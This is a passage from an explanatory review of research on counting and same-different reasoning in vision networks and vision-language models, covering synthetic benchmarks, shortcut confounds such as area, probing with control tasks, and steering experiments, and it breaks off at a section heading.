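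Every design did worst on the last set, probably because it removes two shortcuts at once. When the circles are outlines, the number of white pixels is roughly the perimeter times the line thickness, so fixing the total perimeter also fixes the amount of white. When the circles are filled, the amount of white still falls as 1/n, and three of the four designs did much better on that set.

In most sets, the answers of ResNet-50 and Swin-T also moved from "few" to "many" across three, four and five circles, along a smooth curve like those of people and pigeons. From these results alone, both designs seem to have learned number.

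Transfer between sets was much worse. Networks trained on one set often gave the same answer to every image in another. Networks trained on filled circles with equal total perimeter sometimes gave inverted answers, "many" for one circle and "few" for seven. The formulas predict this for a network that uses area, because the white area decreased with the number of circles in its training images but increased with it in test images with equal-sized circles. Kajić and Nematzadeh suggest the same explanation.

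Mixed sizes gave the best transfer, but it still failed on several sets. Training on five sets considerably improved the results of ResNet-50 and Swin-T on the sixth, but every architecture still failed when the sixth was the set of outlines with equal total perimeter. More variety in training therefore helped but did not remove the dependence on cues other than number.

Some of the failure comes from the readout, the network's last layer. Kajić and Nematzadeh plotted the features of a Swin-T network that was trained on equal-area images and performed poorly on equal-sized ones. The features of the equal-sized images still formed clusters by count, in the right order. The last layer had learned to separate low counts from high ones along a direction that did not suit these images, so a new linear probe trained on their features might have counted well.

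### Whole vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can ask a vision-language model in words how many objects an image contains and accept any number as an answer. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave three open models images of one to ten objects and asked for a number only. One image set had black dots on white, and another had small polygons in random colours. The third had photorealistic pictures of cats, dogs, birds, cars, fish and people, made with a text-to-image program. Such programs don't reliably draw the number requested, so people checked the count in each picture.

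| Model (year of release) | Black dots | Coloured polygons | Photorealistic objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion weights (2023) | 24% | 33% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion weights (2025) | 76% | 54% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion weights (2025) | 73% | 70% | 89% |

Random guessing would score 10%. Che and colleagues emphasise that the models did better on realistic pictures than on the simpler drawings, and attribute this to training data dominated by photographs. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL show this gap, but Qwen2.5-VL scores about the same on the dots and the realistic pictures. The realistic set has only about 180 images, so chance could shift each score on it by three or four points.

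The two Qwen models made small mistakes on dot images, and Qwen2.5-VL was within one of the right count on 96% of the images. LLaVA-1.5 was off by 4.5 on average, partly because Che and colleagues scored an answer without a usable number as −1.

The dots all have a radius of four pixels, so each adds about 50 black pixels and the total black area gives the exact count. Che and colleagues point out that on images this simple, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed the input. The models still got about a quarter or more of the dot images wrong, so they evidently weren't making good use of this shortcut. But because the shortcut exists, a high score on these images would not be evidence of counting.

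These are small open models, and the strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of them in general ability, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the best current systems count. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) cites work from the same year in which two larger models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also miscounted, because they relied on memorised patterns.

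Sengupta and colleagues tested which properties of an image make counting harder. They started from images of up to 50 black discs, then changed one property at a time (the shape, colour or texture of the objects, or the colour or texture of the background). They kept every object in place, so the arrangement of the objects can't explain a change in error. They did not vary the size of the discs, so their design tests sensitivity to appearance but does not address the area confound.

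The error was relative to the true count, so answering 44 for 40 objects was an error of 10%. The four models were Qwen2.5-VL in versions with 7 and 32 billion weights, InternVL3 with 9 billion, and Kimi-VL.

- With plain objects on a coloured background, the average error was 2% to 10% for fewer than ten objects, and 17% to 45% for 40 to 50.
- With plain green objects, the error was 7% to 10%. With cross-hatched objects in the same positions, it was 36% to 80%.
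- Across all counts up to 50, the models gave the exact number for only 9% to 27% of images when the prompt just asked for the number of distinct objects.

The wording of the question also affected accuracy. On textured backgrounds, asking the smaller Qwen model for objects of a named colour cut its average error from 64% to about 21%, probably because the colour indicated what to ignore. When the objects themselves had textures, all four models were less likely to give the exact count if the question described the texture. The count in the image is the same whichever wording is used, so a single prompt gives a noisy measurement of what the image features contain.

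Letting models reason in writing before answering did not reliably help. A reasoning version of Qwen3 had a low error on images of fewer than ten objects, but on larger counts it often failed to reach an answer. With coloured backgrounds, only 85 of its 720 responses to images of ten objects or more contained a usable number. The reasoning version of Kimi-VL did worse than the ordinary one at both small and large counts. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that the models struggle mainly to locate the objects, and much less to reason about them. They tested two reasoning models, both small and from 2025, so that conclusion may not extend to later ones.

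Che and colleagues used a different question format to see how uncertain a model is. They gave Qwen2.5-VL the statement "There are K umbrellas in the image" for every K from 0 to 100 and recorded when it agreed. For a few clearly visible objects, it agreed only with a narrow range of numbers. For crowded or blurred scenes, the range was wider and had gaps. This method can distinguish a nearly certain count from a rough estimate, which a single answer can't do.

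### When counting images become training data

Generated images come with exact labels automatically, which makes them good for training as well as testing. In *R1-V*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-VL, a model with 2 billion weights, on counting questions about CLEVR scenes. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards it for the correct number and for following the required format. The algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to the same question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

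The project's entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a training set of 70,000 CLEVR counting problems and a test set of 200 images from SuperCLEVR, a variant of CLEVR with vehicles instead of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Test accuracy rose from 48.0% to 82.5% after 100 training steps. With 200 images, chance could account for only a few points of that gain.

The gain shows that training on one kind of rendered scene can carry over to another, which CLEVR scores alone could not have shown. But SuperCLEVR images are fairly close to CLEVR images, since both are computer renderings of separate solid objects. The test included no photographs. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to answer in the required format, which earned a separate reward.

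Chen and colleagues also compared this method with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on several tasks, including counting. They report that reinforcement learning generalised better to data unlike the training data, while fine-tuning was sometimes better on data like it. *Reason-RFT* (2025) combines the two, first fine-tuning on written-out reasoning and then applying GRPO, and also reports better generalisation on visual reasoning tasks, including counting. If the training method matters this much, a counting score after training reflects the method at least as much as the model's original features.

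Che and colleagues tested transfer from much simpler images. They fine-tuned their three models on 8,000 drawings of one to ten dots or polygons, with two additions that directed the models' attention to the objects. The table shows the change in accuracy in points. PixMo-Count consists of counting questions about photographs.

| Model | Dots | Polygons | Photorealistic objects | PixMo-Count | CountBenchQA |
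|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | +51.2 | +39.2 | +5.8 | +0.8 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +13.1 | +25.4 | +11.4 | +5.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | +22.2 | +23.1 | +2.4 | +8.2 | +2.2 |

Accuracy improved in every case, but mostly by much less on pictures unlike the training images. The gap was largest for LLaVA-1.5, whose accuracy rose from 24% to 75% on dot images but by less than one percentage point on PixMo-Count. Judging it by dot images after this training would greatly overestimate how well it counts objects in photographs.

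Che and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL gained an average of 8.36 points on unfamiliar images. That average covers the photorealistic set and PixMo-Count, and including CountBenchQA lowers it to about 6.1. Plain fine-tuning, without the two additions, accounted for a little over half of the gain on each of the first two sets.

They also tested counts outside the fine-tuning range. Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned on one to ten objects, improved from 35% to 48% on 11 to 20 dots and from 10% to 18% on 21 to 30. This is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it appears, because Qwen3-VL already used the larger numbers with some success before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning needed only to improve an existing ability. The test images also contained dots, and if these were the same fixed size as before, their total area still determined the count.

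More surprisingly, training on counting slightly improved Qwen2.5-VL on three general visual question-answering benchmarks, by 1.54 points on average. As a control, Che and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to name the colour or shape of a single drawn object. It learned that task almost perfectly but lost 0.3 points on the general benchmarks, which makes it less likely that any training on drawings would have had the same effect as counting. However, the two runs differed in several settings, and gains of one or two points per benchmark are small, so the claim that training on counting improves visual reasoning in general needs replication.

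Companies now train new models on counting examples. Che and colleagues note that Qwen3-VL had more counting data than Qwen2.5-VL. A good score on familiar kinds of drawings may therefore come from training on similar ones. VTAB forbids pre-training on test tasks, but this rule is hard to enforce for a model whose training data are not public. Researchers can reduce the problem by writing a new image generator for each evaluation, with shapes, sizes and backgrounds that the model is unlikely to have seen in counting examples.

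## Puzzles about the relations between shapes

Each object in a counting image adds to the total area and perimeter, so either can stand in for the count. Researchers can avoid such shortcuts by making the label depend on a relation between objects. The relation they have studied most is whether two shapes in an image are the same. Any shape can appear with its own copy or with a different shape, so neither shape alone gives any information about the answer.

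A readout that only adds up evidence from each shape cannot solve the same-different task. Let f(A) be what shape A adds to the score for "same" when it is on the left, and g(A) what it adds on the right. For two shapes A and B, the two "same" images score f(A) + g(A) and f(B) + g(B), and the two "different" images score f(A) + g(B) and f(B) + g(A). Both pairs have the same sum, so the readout can't score both "same" images above both "different" ones. If a linear probe on frozen features succeeds, the features must therefore already encode a comparison of the shapes.

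### The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test

The standard collection of such tasks is the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), which Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011) used in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* to measure how far computers lagged behind people. It has 23 problems, each with two categories of 128 × 128 pixel black-and-white images. In problem 1, every image shows two random closed outlines, which are identical except for position in the first category and different in the second. In problem 4, a small shape is either inside or outside a large one. In problem 9, the largest of three shapes is either between the other two or at one end.

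For each category, a program draws random outlines and places them according to the rule. Formally, each category is a probability distribution over images, and no image can come from both categories, so anyone who knows the rule can always answer correctly. The program can produce any number of images, and memorising the outlines is useless because they are new each time.

Twenty people aged 18 to 21 tried all 23 problems. They saw one image at a time, chose a category and learned whether they were right. They solved a problem if they gave seven correct answers in a row within 35 images. They succeeded in 397 of 460 attempts, and on average the run of seven began after about six images. The best learning program that Fleuret and colleagues tried was no better than guessing after ten images. After 10,000, its error rate was below 10% on 11 of the 23 problems.

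Problem 1 was among those 11, but the result depended on the features. The error was 42.7% with features that counted black pixels in rectangles, and 1.6% with features that included a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly stripes of each width and direction occur in an image. This is probably because two identical shapes cancel each other exactly at certain stripe widths, which two different shapes rarely do. The program could therefore solve the problem without separating the image into two objects.

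Some problems also had confounds, although Fleuret and colleagues had equalised the average number of black pixels between categories. In problem 8, the small shape is inside the large one only in the first category, so the black pixels are less spread out there. A threshold on their variance gave an error of only 9%.

### New drawings of the same rule

*Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) reported that convolutional networks fail completely at same-different tasks once the images vary too much to memorise, and argued that feedback mechanisms such as attention might be essential. Funke, Borowski and colleagues disagreed in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), because the earlier networks had at most six layers and a ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and no feedback, learned the task.

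Both sides had tested networks on new images from the same program that drew the training images. Puebla and Bowers (2022) argued in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* that such tests don't show whether a network has learned the relation, because the network may rely on details of the drawing style. They wrote nine new programs that kept the rule of problem 1 but drew different kinds of shape. They took ResNets pre-trained on ImageNet or on sketches, trained them on 28,000 images of the original problem, and tested them on images from all ten programs.

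Their measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen "same" image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "different" one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for the best ResNet-50.

| Test images | What is new about them | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original outlines | Nothing | above 0.9 |
| Irregular polygons, regular polygons, open polygons | Straight edges, or a gap in the outline | 0.8 or higher |
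| Wider lines | Lines two pixels wide instead of one | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Scrambled shapes | In "different" images, one shape is a cut-up copy of the other | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Random colour, filled shapes | Coloured outlines, or solid black shapes | 0.7 or lower |
| Lines, arrows | In "different" images, the two shapes have the same parts, joined or pointing the opposite way | 0.7 or lower |

Training on more styles helped only partly. When Puebla and Bowers trained on nine sets and tested on the tenth, performance generally improved, but every model still did poorly on the "lines" set. They then trained on all ten sets and tested on four more: rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The networks did acceptably on rectangles but poorly on the other three, mostly because they called different shapes "same". They did poorly on the connected squares even though these differed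 from the shapes in the "lines" set only by one added horizontal line.

The network still did poorly on some sets when it was given the two shapes as separate images, so that it didn't have to find them. Puebla and Bowers concluded that learning the same-different relation was beyond current convolutional networks. Funke accepted that the networks hadn't generalised the concept, but told the magazine Nautilus that she would be very careful about claiming that convolutional networks in general cannot learn it. Puebla and Bowers had varied the training images a great deal, but had tried few kinds of pre-training and no transformers.

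### Pre-trained transformers

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, starting each from random, ImageNet or CLIP weights. They used four sets of images: SVRT-style squiggles, handwritten characters, shapes with colour and texture, and photographs of objects on a white background. Each set had 1,600 objects, divided so that no test object appeared in training. Each image showed two objects at random positions, either identical pixel for pixel or different.

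Every network was fine-tuned on 6,400 images from one set and tested on all four. Starting from random weights, neither design did better than guessing on squiggles, even after training on them. The CLIP-pretrained transformer did far better. Each score in the table is the median of five runs.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs | Average on the three unseen sets |
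|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% | 68.5% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 72.6% |

Fine-tuning on squiggles, the plainest images, transferred almost perfectly to the other three sets. Fine-tuning on photographs, which are closest to CLIP's training data, gave 50% accuracy on squiggles, the same as guessing.

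Tartaglini and colleagues traced the difference to shortcuts based on colour and texture. After fine-tuning on the coloured shapes, the CLIP transformer answered "same" for 89% of pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in outline. After fine-tuning on the same shapes in plain grey, it did so for only 2%. When the training images have no colour or texture, the network has to compare outlines, which also works on objects that have colour.

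Pre-training and network design both mattered. A ResNet-50 with CLIP weights averaged 83.9% on the unseen sets after fine-tuning on squiggles, 14 points below the transformer. Linear probes on the CLIP transformer's features, with no fine-tuning, scored 80% to 100% on new objects of the kind they had trained on, so the features already contained much of the information needed for the comparison. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest this may be because CLIP's training data is larger and more varied, or because its captions can contain phrases such as "two of".

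The networks could also have learned to match pixels, since "same" objects were exact copies. To check this, the team rendered 1,024 scenes of three-dimensional objects on a table, where rotation and lighting make the pixels of two copies differ. The CLIP transformers scored 80% to 90% without further training, and no other combination generalised consistently. However, one of the five runs on squiggles transferred much worse than the rest, so a researcher who trained the network only once could have reached the opposite conclusion.

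### Thirteen unseen kinds of drawing

The two studies had tested different kinds of generalisation. In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, Puebla and Bowers (2024) objected that Tartaglini's team had tested its model on only nine of their 13 redrawn sets and omitted four of the hardest. They fine-tuned a CLIP transformer of the same size on problem 1 and tested it on all 13. It averaged 72.7%, compared with 68.9% for an ImageNet ResNet-50. GAMR, which moves its attention from place to place and stores what it finds in memory, did best of the seven networks, at 79.8%.

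CLIP's transformer thus scored about 98% on unseen images in one study and 73% in the other. Some of the gap may come from the set-up, since Tartaglini and colleagues thickened the squiggles' outlines to three pixels on a larger image and searched many training settings for each network. But the more important reason is probably how much the two objects in a "different" pair differ. Two photographs of unrelated objects differ almost everywhere, so a rough comparison is enough to tell them apart. In Puebla and Bowers's harder sets, the two shapes share most of their parts and may differ only by one reversed join or a few pixels of length. This may explain why photographs were the easier test, even though they look much less like squiggles than arrows do.

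A test of this relation therefore has to vary how the drawings look and, separately, how small the difference between "different" shapes can be. If it varies only the look, a high score may just show that the network can detect large differences in many styles.

Kolner, Ortner and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made the most progress on the 13 sets, with a network designed for such tasks. It finds the places in the image that differ most from their surroundings, such as corners, and cuts out a small patch at each. The rest of the network receives the patches and their locations as two separate sequences. It uses the patches to determine which locations to combine, but the combined content comes from the locations, so the answer depends less on how the shapes look.

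| Network, trained on problem 1 only | Average accuracy on the 13 unseen sets |
|---|---|
| Kolner's network | 89.6% |
| GAMR | 79.8% |
| ResNet | 71.2% |
| Plain transformer | 50.0% |

Kolner's network was slightly weaker on straight lines and rectangles than on the other sets. In both sets, the "different" shapes are of the same kind and may differ by as little as four pixels in length, width or height, which probably explains the difficulty. The network had no pre-training, so its success comes from its design and isn't evidence about reusing features. The plain transformer, which also started from random weights, did no better than chance on any set. The CLIP transformer's 72.7% is therefore a gain from pre-training, though it is well below the 98%.

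A network can also fail because a test unintentionally holds some property constant. In *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, Puebla and Bowers (2023) tested a network whose designers had reported that it learned abstract rules. It did no better than guessing on any of the 14 sets, including the original one. Further analysis showed that it could learn the task only when each shape was in the centre of its image.

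### Learning a rule from twenty examples

Several of SVRT's 23 problems overlap because they depend on the same comparison of shapes. *A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2022) introduced Compositional Visual Relations (CVR), which systematically combines nine elementary relations (shape, position, size, colour, rotation, flip, count, inside and contact) into 103 rules. One rule is that objects with the same shape also have the same size. Each problem shows four images, and the network must pick the one that breaks the rule. Random guessing scores 25%.

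CVR measures how quickly a network learns. Zerroug and colleagues trained each one with 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 examples per rule and combined the accuracies into one score:

sample efficiency score = Σ wₙaₙ / Σ wₙ, with wₙ = 1/(1 + log n)

where aₙ is the accuracy after n examples and log is the natural logarithm. The accuracy after 20 examples has about twice the weight of the accuracy after 1,000.

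They also tested 21 people on 45 of the rules, with 20 examples of each.

| Learner | 20 examples per rule | 1,000 examples per rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78.7% | not tested |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised pre-training | 45.7% | 78.3% |
| Vision transformer, self-supervised pre-training | 38.7% | 60.3% |
| ResNet-50, random weights | 28.0% | 57.9% |

The best network needed 50 times as many examples as people to reach the same accuracy, even though it had the advantage of pre-training on a million unlabelled images from CVR itself. Because of this pre-training, which VTAB's rules would forbid, the features did not have to generalise to a new domain.

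When examples were scarce, features learned from other data were much less useful. On all 103 rules with 20 examples each, the self-supervised ResNet-50 scored 44.3%, an ImageNet one 32.0% and a CLIP transformer 31.1%. With 1,000 examples, the CLIP transformer scored 78.8%, almost as high as the self-supervised ResNet-50's 79.2%. With 10,000, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights reached 93.7%, slightly above the self-supervised version. As with CLEVR counting, pre-training helped only when labels were scarce.

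Zerroug and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between elementary relations and their combinations. Networks that first learned the elementary relations usually learned the combinations from fewer examples, and convolutional networks gained the most. Networks trained on a combination, then tested on its elementary relations without further training, did worse on those relations than on the combination. A network that had solved the combination by working out its parts should have done well on them. Most networks solved the elementary counting rule but struggled when it was combined with others, and the team suspects that they were adding up pixels.

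### Relations in vision-language models

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test from child psychology to vision-language models. Two sample images share a made-up name, such as "XXX", and the model must say which of two further images is also an XXX. One shows entirely new objects in the samples' pattern, for instance small-large-small. The other reuses the samples' objects but breaks the pattern. Neither answer is strictly wrong, so the score is the share of trials in which the model chooses the pattern. Young children tend to choose the familiar objects, while adults tend to choose the pattern.

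GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the pattern every time. Of two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 32% of trials when it answered directly and 83% when the prompt asked it to think step by step, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 43% and 100%. The image features were presumably the same under both prompts, so the result for Haiku shows how much the readout matters here too.

The 100% scores call for some caution because the images contain a simpler cue. By the paper's definitions, all objects within a sample have the same shape, as do all objects in the image that keeps the pattern, while the image that reuses old objects mixes shapes. A model could always pick the image that keeps the pattern by checking only whether all the objects in an image have the same shape, without using size or colour.

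The models don't seem to rely on that cue alone. When Minegishi and colleagues made small random changes to the objects' colours and sizes but not their shapes, all four open models they show chose the pattern less often. The rate fell from about 100% to 92% for a Gemma model with 26 billion weights, and from about 75% to 50% for a smaller one. GPT-5.4 fell to 82.5% on a harder relation, equality of number.

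## Looking for the count inside the network

A vision-language model may miscount because its internal layers lose the correct count or because it fails to turn that count into the right answer. To find out which, researchers train probes on those layers to detect the count, and they alter the layers to see whether the answer changes.

### What a probe's success shows

In a generated picture of five blocks, the pixels already determine the answer. Each layer of a network computes its output from the output of earlier layers, so no layer can contain information about the picture that the pixels lack. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality:

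I(count; features) ≤ I(count; pixels)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A probe that reads the count from a layer therefore shows how accessible the network has made the count, not that the network added information about it.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* tests linear probes on simulated street scenes with up to four pedestrians. In Ovis2.5, a small vision-language model, a probe on the image network gave the right number 72.8% of the time, and a probe on the last layer of the language model was right 88.9% of the time. The language model receives information about the scene only through the image network, so it cannot have added any, but it made the count easier to read. Part of the gain may also come from the set-up, because the probe on the image network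 read only the average over all patches, which discards information.

A larger probe can do more of the counting itself, and a large enough one could learn to count even if the features were just a copy of the pixels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model was trained on its test questions, concludes from earlier work that probe accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated baseline.

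### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed such a baseline in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a text network from 2018, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these labels at random and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "table" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

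The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes label parts of speech equally well. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could also learn most of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar.

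The baseline can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Later work found problems with the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task only memorises, so the task is nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that a probe learns a control task regardless of the features. Control accuracy dropped substantially when the features came from a network with random weights, so the control score partly measures the features. Selectivity is therefore a rough correction and doesn't replace the comparison with an untrained network.

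*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes control tasks more loosely, as random labels on the inputs. For pictures, this usually means shuffling the counts among them. No rule then connects a new picture to its label, so any probe can only guess. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran controls of this kind on sequence tasks. On a task with two possible answers, control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. Such controls catch errors such as test data leaking into training, but they don't measure how much a probe can memorise, because a huge probe would also score 50%.

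A closer CLEVR equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task would assign a random number from three to ten to each combination of shape, material and colour, and label each scene with the number assigned to its nearest object. There are 48 combinations, so doing well would show that the probe can memorise 48 arbitrary pairs.

### Counting stones on a Go board

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used probes to investigate why these models fail at large counts. They trained a small vision-language model from scratch, which let them control which numbers appeared in its training data, and in which form.

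The images are Go boards of 19 × 19 points with black stones in random places, and the model must count the black stones. The boards also have white stones, up to 30 more or fewer than the black ones, so the model can't rely on the total number of stones. Each stone is 14 × 14 pixels, the same size as the patches the image network cuts the board into, so each of the 361 patches covers one point.

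Pang and colleagues first trained the language network to count a target character in strings of text, with up to 99 targets. They then trained the whole model on boards with 0 to 49 black stones, while continuing the text training. The model had therefore practised writing numbers such as 75, but only in answer to text.

The model counted characters perfectly up to 99 and stones perfectly up to 49, but its accuracy on stones was 0% above 49. Its wrong answers were mostly 49, small numbers such as 5 and 6, or blank.

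The small numbers may come from how the model learned to write its answers. It writes numbers digit by digit, and in its image training every answer that began with a digit from 5 to 9 had only one digit. When it answers "5" for a board with 57 stones, it could be writing the correct first digit and then stopping, as it learned to do in training. If so, the answer "5" should come mostly from boards with 50 to 59 stones.

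To check whether the image network still encoded the stones, the team trained a linear probe on its output, using only boards with 0 to 49 black stones. The probe classifies each patch by whether it contains a black stone, and the team added up the detections. The sum matched the true count up to 120.

They also tested whether the model could compare quantities it couldn't name. It received a board and a list of characters and had to answer "True" if there were as many stones as characters and "False" if not. The training boards again had at most 49 stones. Accuracy declined from 50 to 99 stones but stayed above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. From 100 to 120 stones, it was no better than guessing. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which gives matching 110 stones to 110 characters as an example of what the model can do.

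In a third test, Pang and colleagues masked the patches of k stones that the probe had detected, so that the rest of the model could not use them. If the model relies on those patches, its answer should drop by exactly k. It did so almost every time for one to three stones, and in about three quarters of cases for five. The test covered only boards with up to 49 stones, so it shows how the model counts when it succeeds but gives no direct evidence about its failure above 49.

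Pang and colleagues conclude that the network detects the stones and encodes their quantity, but doesn't link that quantity to the number word. Under what they call the fractured magnitude hypothesis, the model learns one representation of number for images and another for text, and connects them only for the numbers it encountered in both forms.

Part of the evidence comes from attention heads, which move information between parts of the input. In 73.6% of cases, the heads the model needed for counting stones did not overlap with those it needed for counting characters. But according to the paper's appendix, the language network has only four heads. If each task needed one head, picked at random, the two heads would differ 75% of the time, so the 73.6% figure is weak evidence without a baseline.

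### Detecting stones and holding a total

The probe's result is also weaker than it appears, because the experimenters do the adding. Their estimate is

estimated count = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

where zᵢ is the list of features for patch i, and f is 1 if the probe detects a black stone and 0 otherwise. The probe can handle 120 stones after training on at most 49 because it never has to represent a count. A black stone on a crowded board looks the same as one on a sparse board. The result shows that the image network encodes where the stones are, which doesn't require any part of the network to hold the total.

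Encoding stones is easy in this set-up because each stone lines up with one patch. A rule that checks whether each patch is mostly black would give the same total from the raw pixels, without a network. If each object covered several patches, the sum would count patches instead of objects, and so measure area. The white stones don't remove this confound between count and area, because all the black stones are the same size.

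The probe result is still encouraging for using the image network as a feature extractor. If each black stone adds about the same amount to some weighted sum of its patch's features, the average of that sum over all patches rises linearly with the number of stones. A linear regression on averaged features could then predict counts above 49.

A vision-language model has to do this adding itself. It processes the image patches and the words of the question as a sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next word of its answer from the features of the last token, so the total has to reach that token.

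Pang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on every layer of the small model, using examples with 0 to 49 stones, and report 100% accuracy on examples with 50 to 99. They take this to mean that the last layer encodes the exact number. But a classifier can't output counts outside its training range, so these classifiers must also be detecting individual stones.

The comparison test is better evidence of a sense of quantity, because the network itself makes the comparison. But two collections can be matched without a number for either, as when a person pairs cups with saucers. The score also depends on how far apart the two counts were in the unequal pairs, since a rough estimate is enough to tell 60 from 90.

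### The same test on a large model

Pang and colleagues repeated parts of the study on Qwen3-VL with 32 billion weights. They used boards of 6 × 6 points with up to 20 black stones, and again scaled the stones to match the model's image tokens. They prompted the model to reason in writing before answering.

Qwen3-VL counted small numbers of characters perfectly, and its accuracy stayed above 50% for larger numbers. Its accuracy on stones fell sharply above five stones and approached zero by 15. Summing the detections of a probe on the image network gave a count that was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Probes on the language model stayed above 99% accuracy for the first 40 layers and declined slightly in the last 20.

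As in the small model, the stones were readable but the answers were wrong. However, the small model failed on quantities it had never been shown in images, while Qwen3-VL failed on quantities as low as six, which its training data must have contained many times. A missing link for unseen numbers can't explain Qwen3-VL's failures. Its answers were also spread widely around the true count, while the small model's clustered on a few numbers.

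### Reading the count from the last token

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, placed their main probes on the last token, which avoids the problem of whether the network or the probe does the adding. They studied InternVL2 with 1 and 4 billion weights and Qwen3-VL with 2 and 8 billion. They generated images of one to nine objects of a fixed size, in four sets that vary colour and shape. At every layer, they trained separate probes to predict the true count, the number the model would answer, and whether that answer would be wrong.

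Most of the probes for the true count had F1 scores above 80%, and on the larger Qwen3-VL the scores were nearly perfect. The F1 score combines the share of a class's cases that a probe finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Linear classifiers did about as well as a probe with a hidden layer, so the probes are less likely to have learned to count by themselves. The smaller InternVL2 itself answered correctly on only 24% to 30% of the images, but this comparison favours the probes, which were trained on about 940 labelled images per set.

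The true count was readable in earlier layers than the models' own answers, which were most readable near the last layer. El-Shangiti and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encode the correct count well before they compute their answers.

A linear regression, which outputs a single number, predicted the count poorly, especially from later layers. If only a classifier can recover the count, the representation may not help with more than nine objects, but the study didn't test larger counts.

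The team measured the angles between the feature directions used by the probes for the true count and those used by the probes for the model's answer. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The similarity was limited for linear probes and almost zero for nonlinear ones, and the team concluded that the correct count is only weakly connected to what the model writes. This comparison also needs a baseline. Unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so two nonlinear probes trained on the same labels from different random starting weights might also have a similarity near zero.

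A further experiment altered the features of the smaller InternVL2. At the best layer, the team added a vector to the last token:

d = (w_true − w_answer) / ‖w_true − w_answer‖

w_true is the probe's weight vector for the correct count, and w_answer is its weight vector for the count the model had given. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on the images with mixed colours and shapes, and by six to eight points on two other sets. Random vectors of the same length gave no such gain and eventually lowered accuracy, so the gain depends on the vector's direction.

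This shows that the model's answer depends on the direction the probe found. It does not show that the model had the right count, because the experimenters used the correct answer to choose the vector. Even with that help, accuracy stayed below 50%.

El-Shangiti and colleagues identify a confound in the probes for errors. Models make more mistakes on images with more objects, so a probe on the image network can predict errors by detecting crowded scenes. The same could be true of the probes on the last token. Their scores above 90% for the smaller InternVL2 are also less impressive than they look, because the model is wrong about three quarters of the time. If the scores are for detecting wrong answers, a probe that always predicted "wrong" would get about 85%.

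The error probes were still useful in practice. When one flagged an answer, the team told the model that the answer was definitely wrong and asked again, which raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average. For the smaller InternVL2 on mixed colours and shapes, asking again only after a flag raised accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8%, while asking again every time lowered it to 23.5%.

### Following the count through the layers

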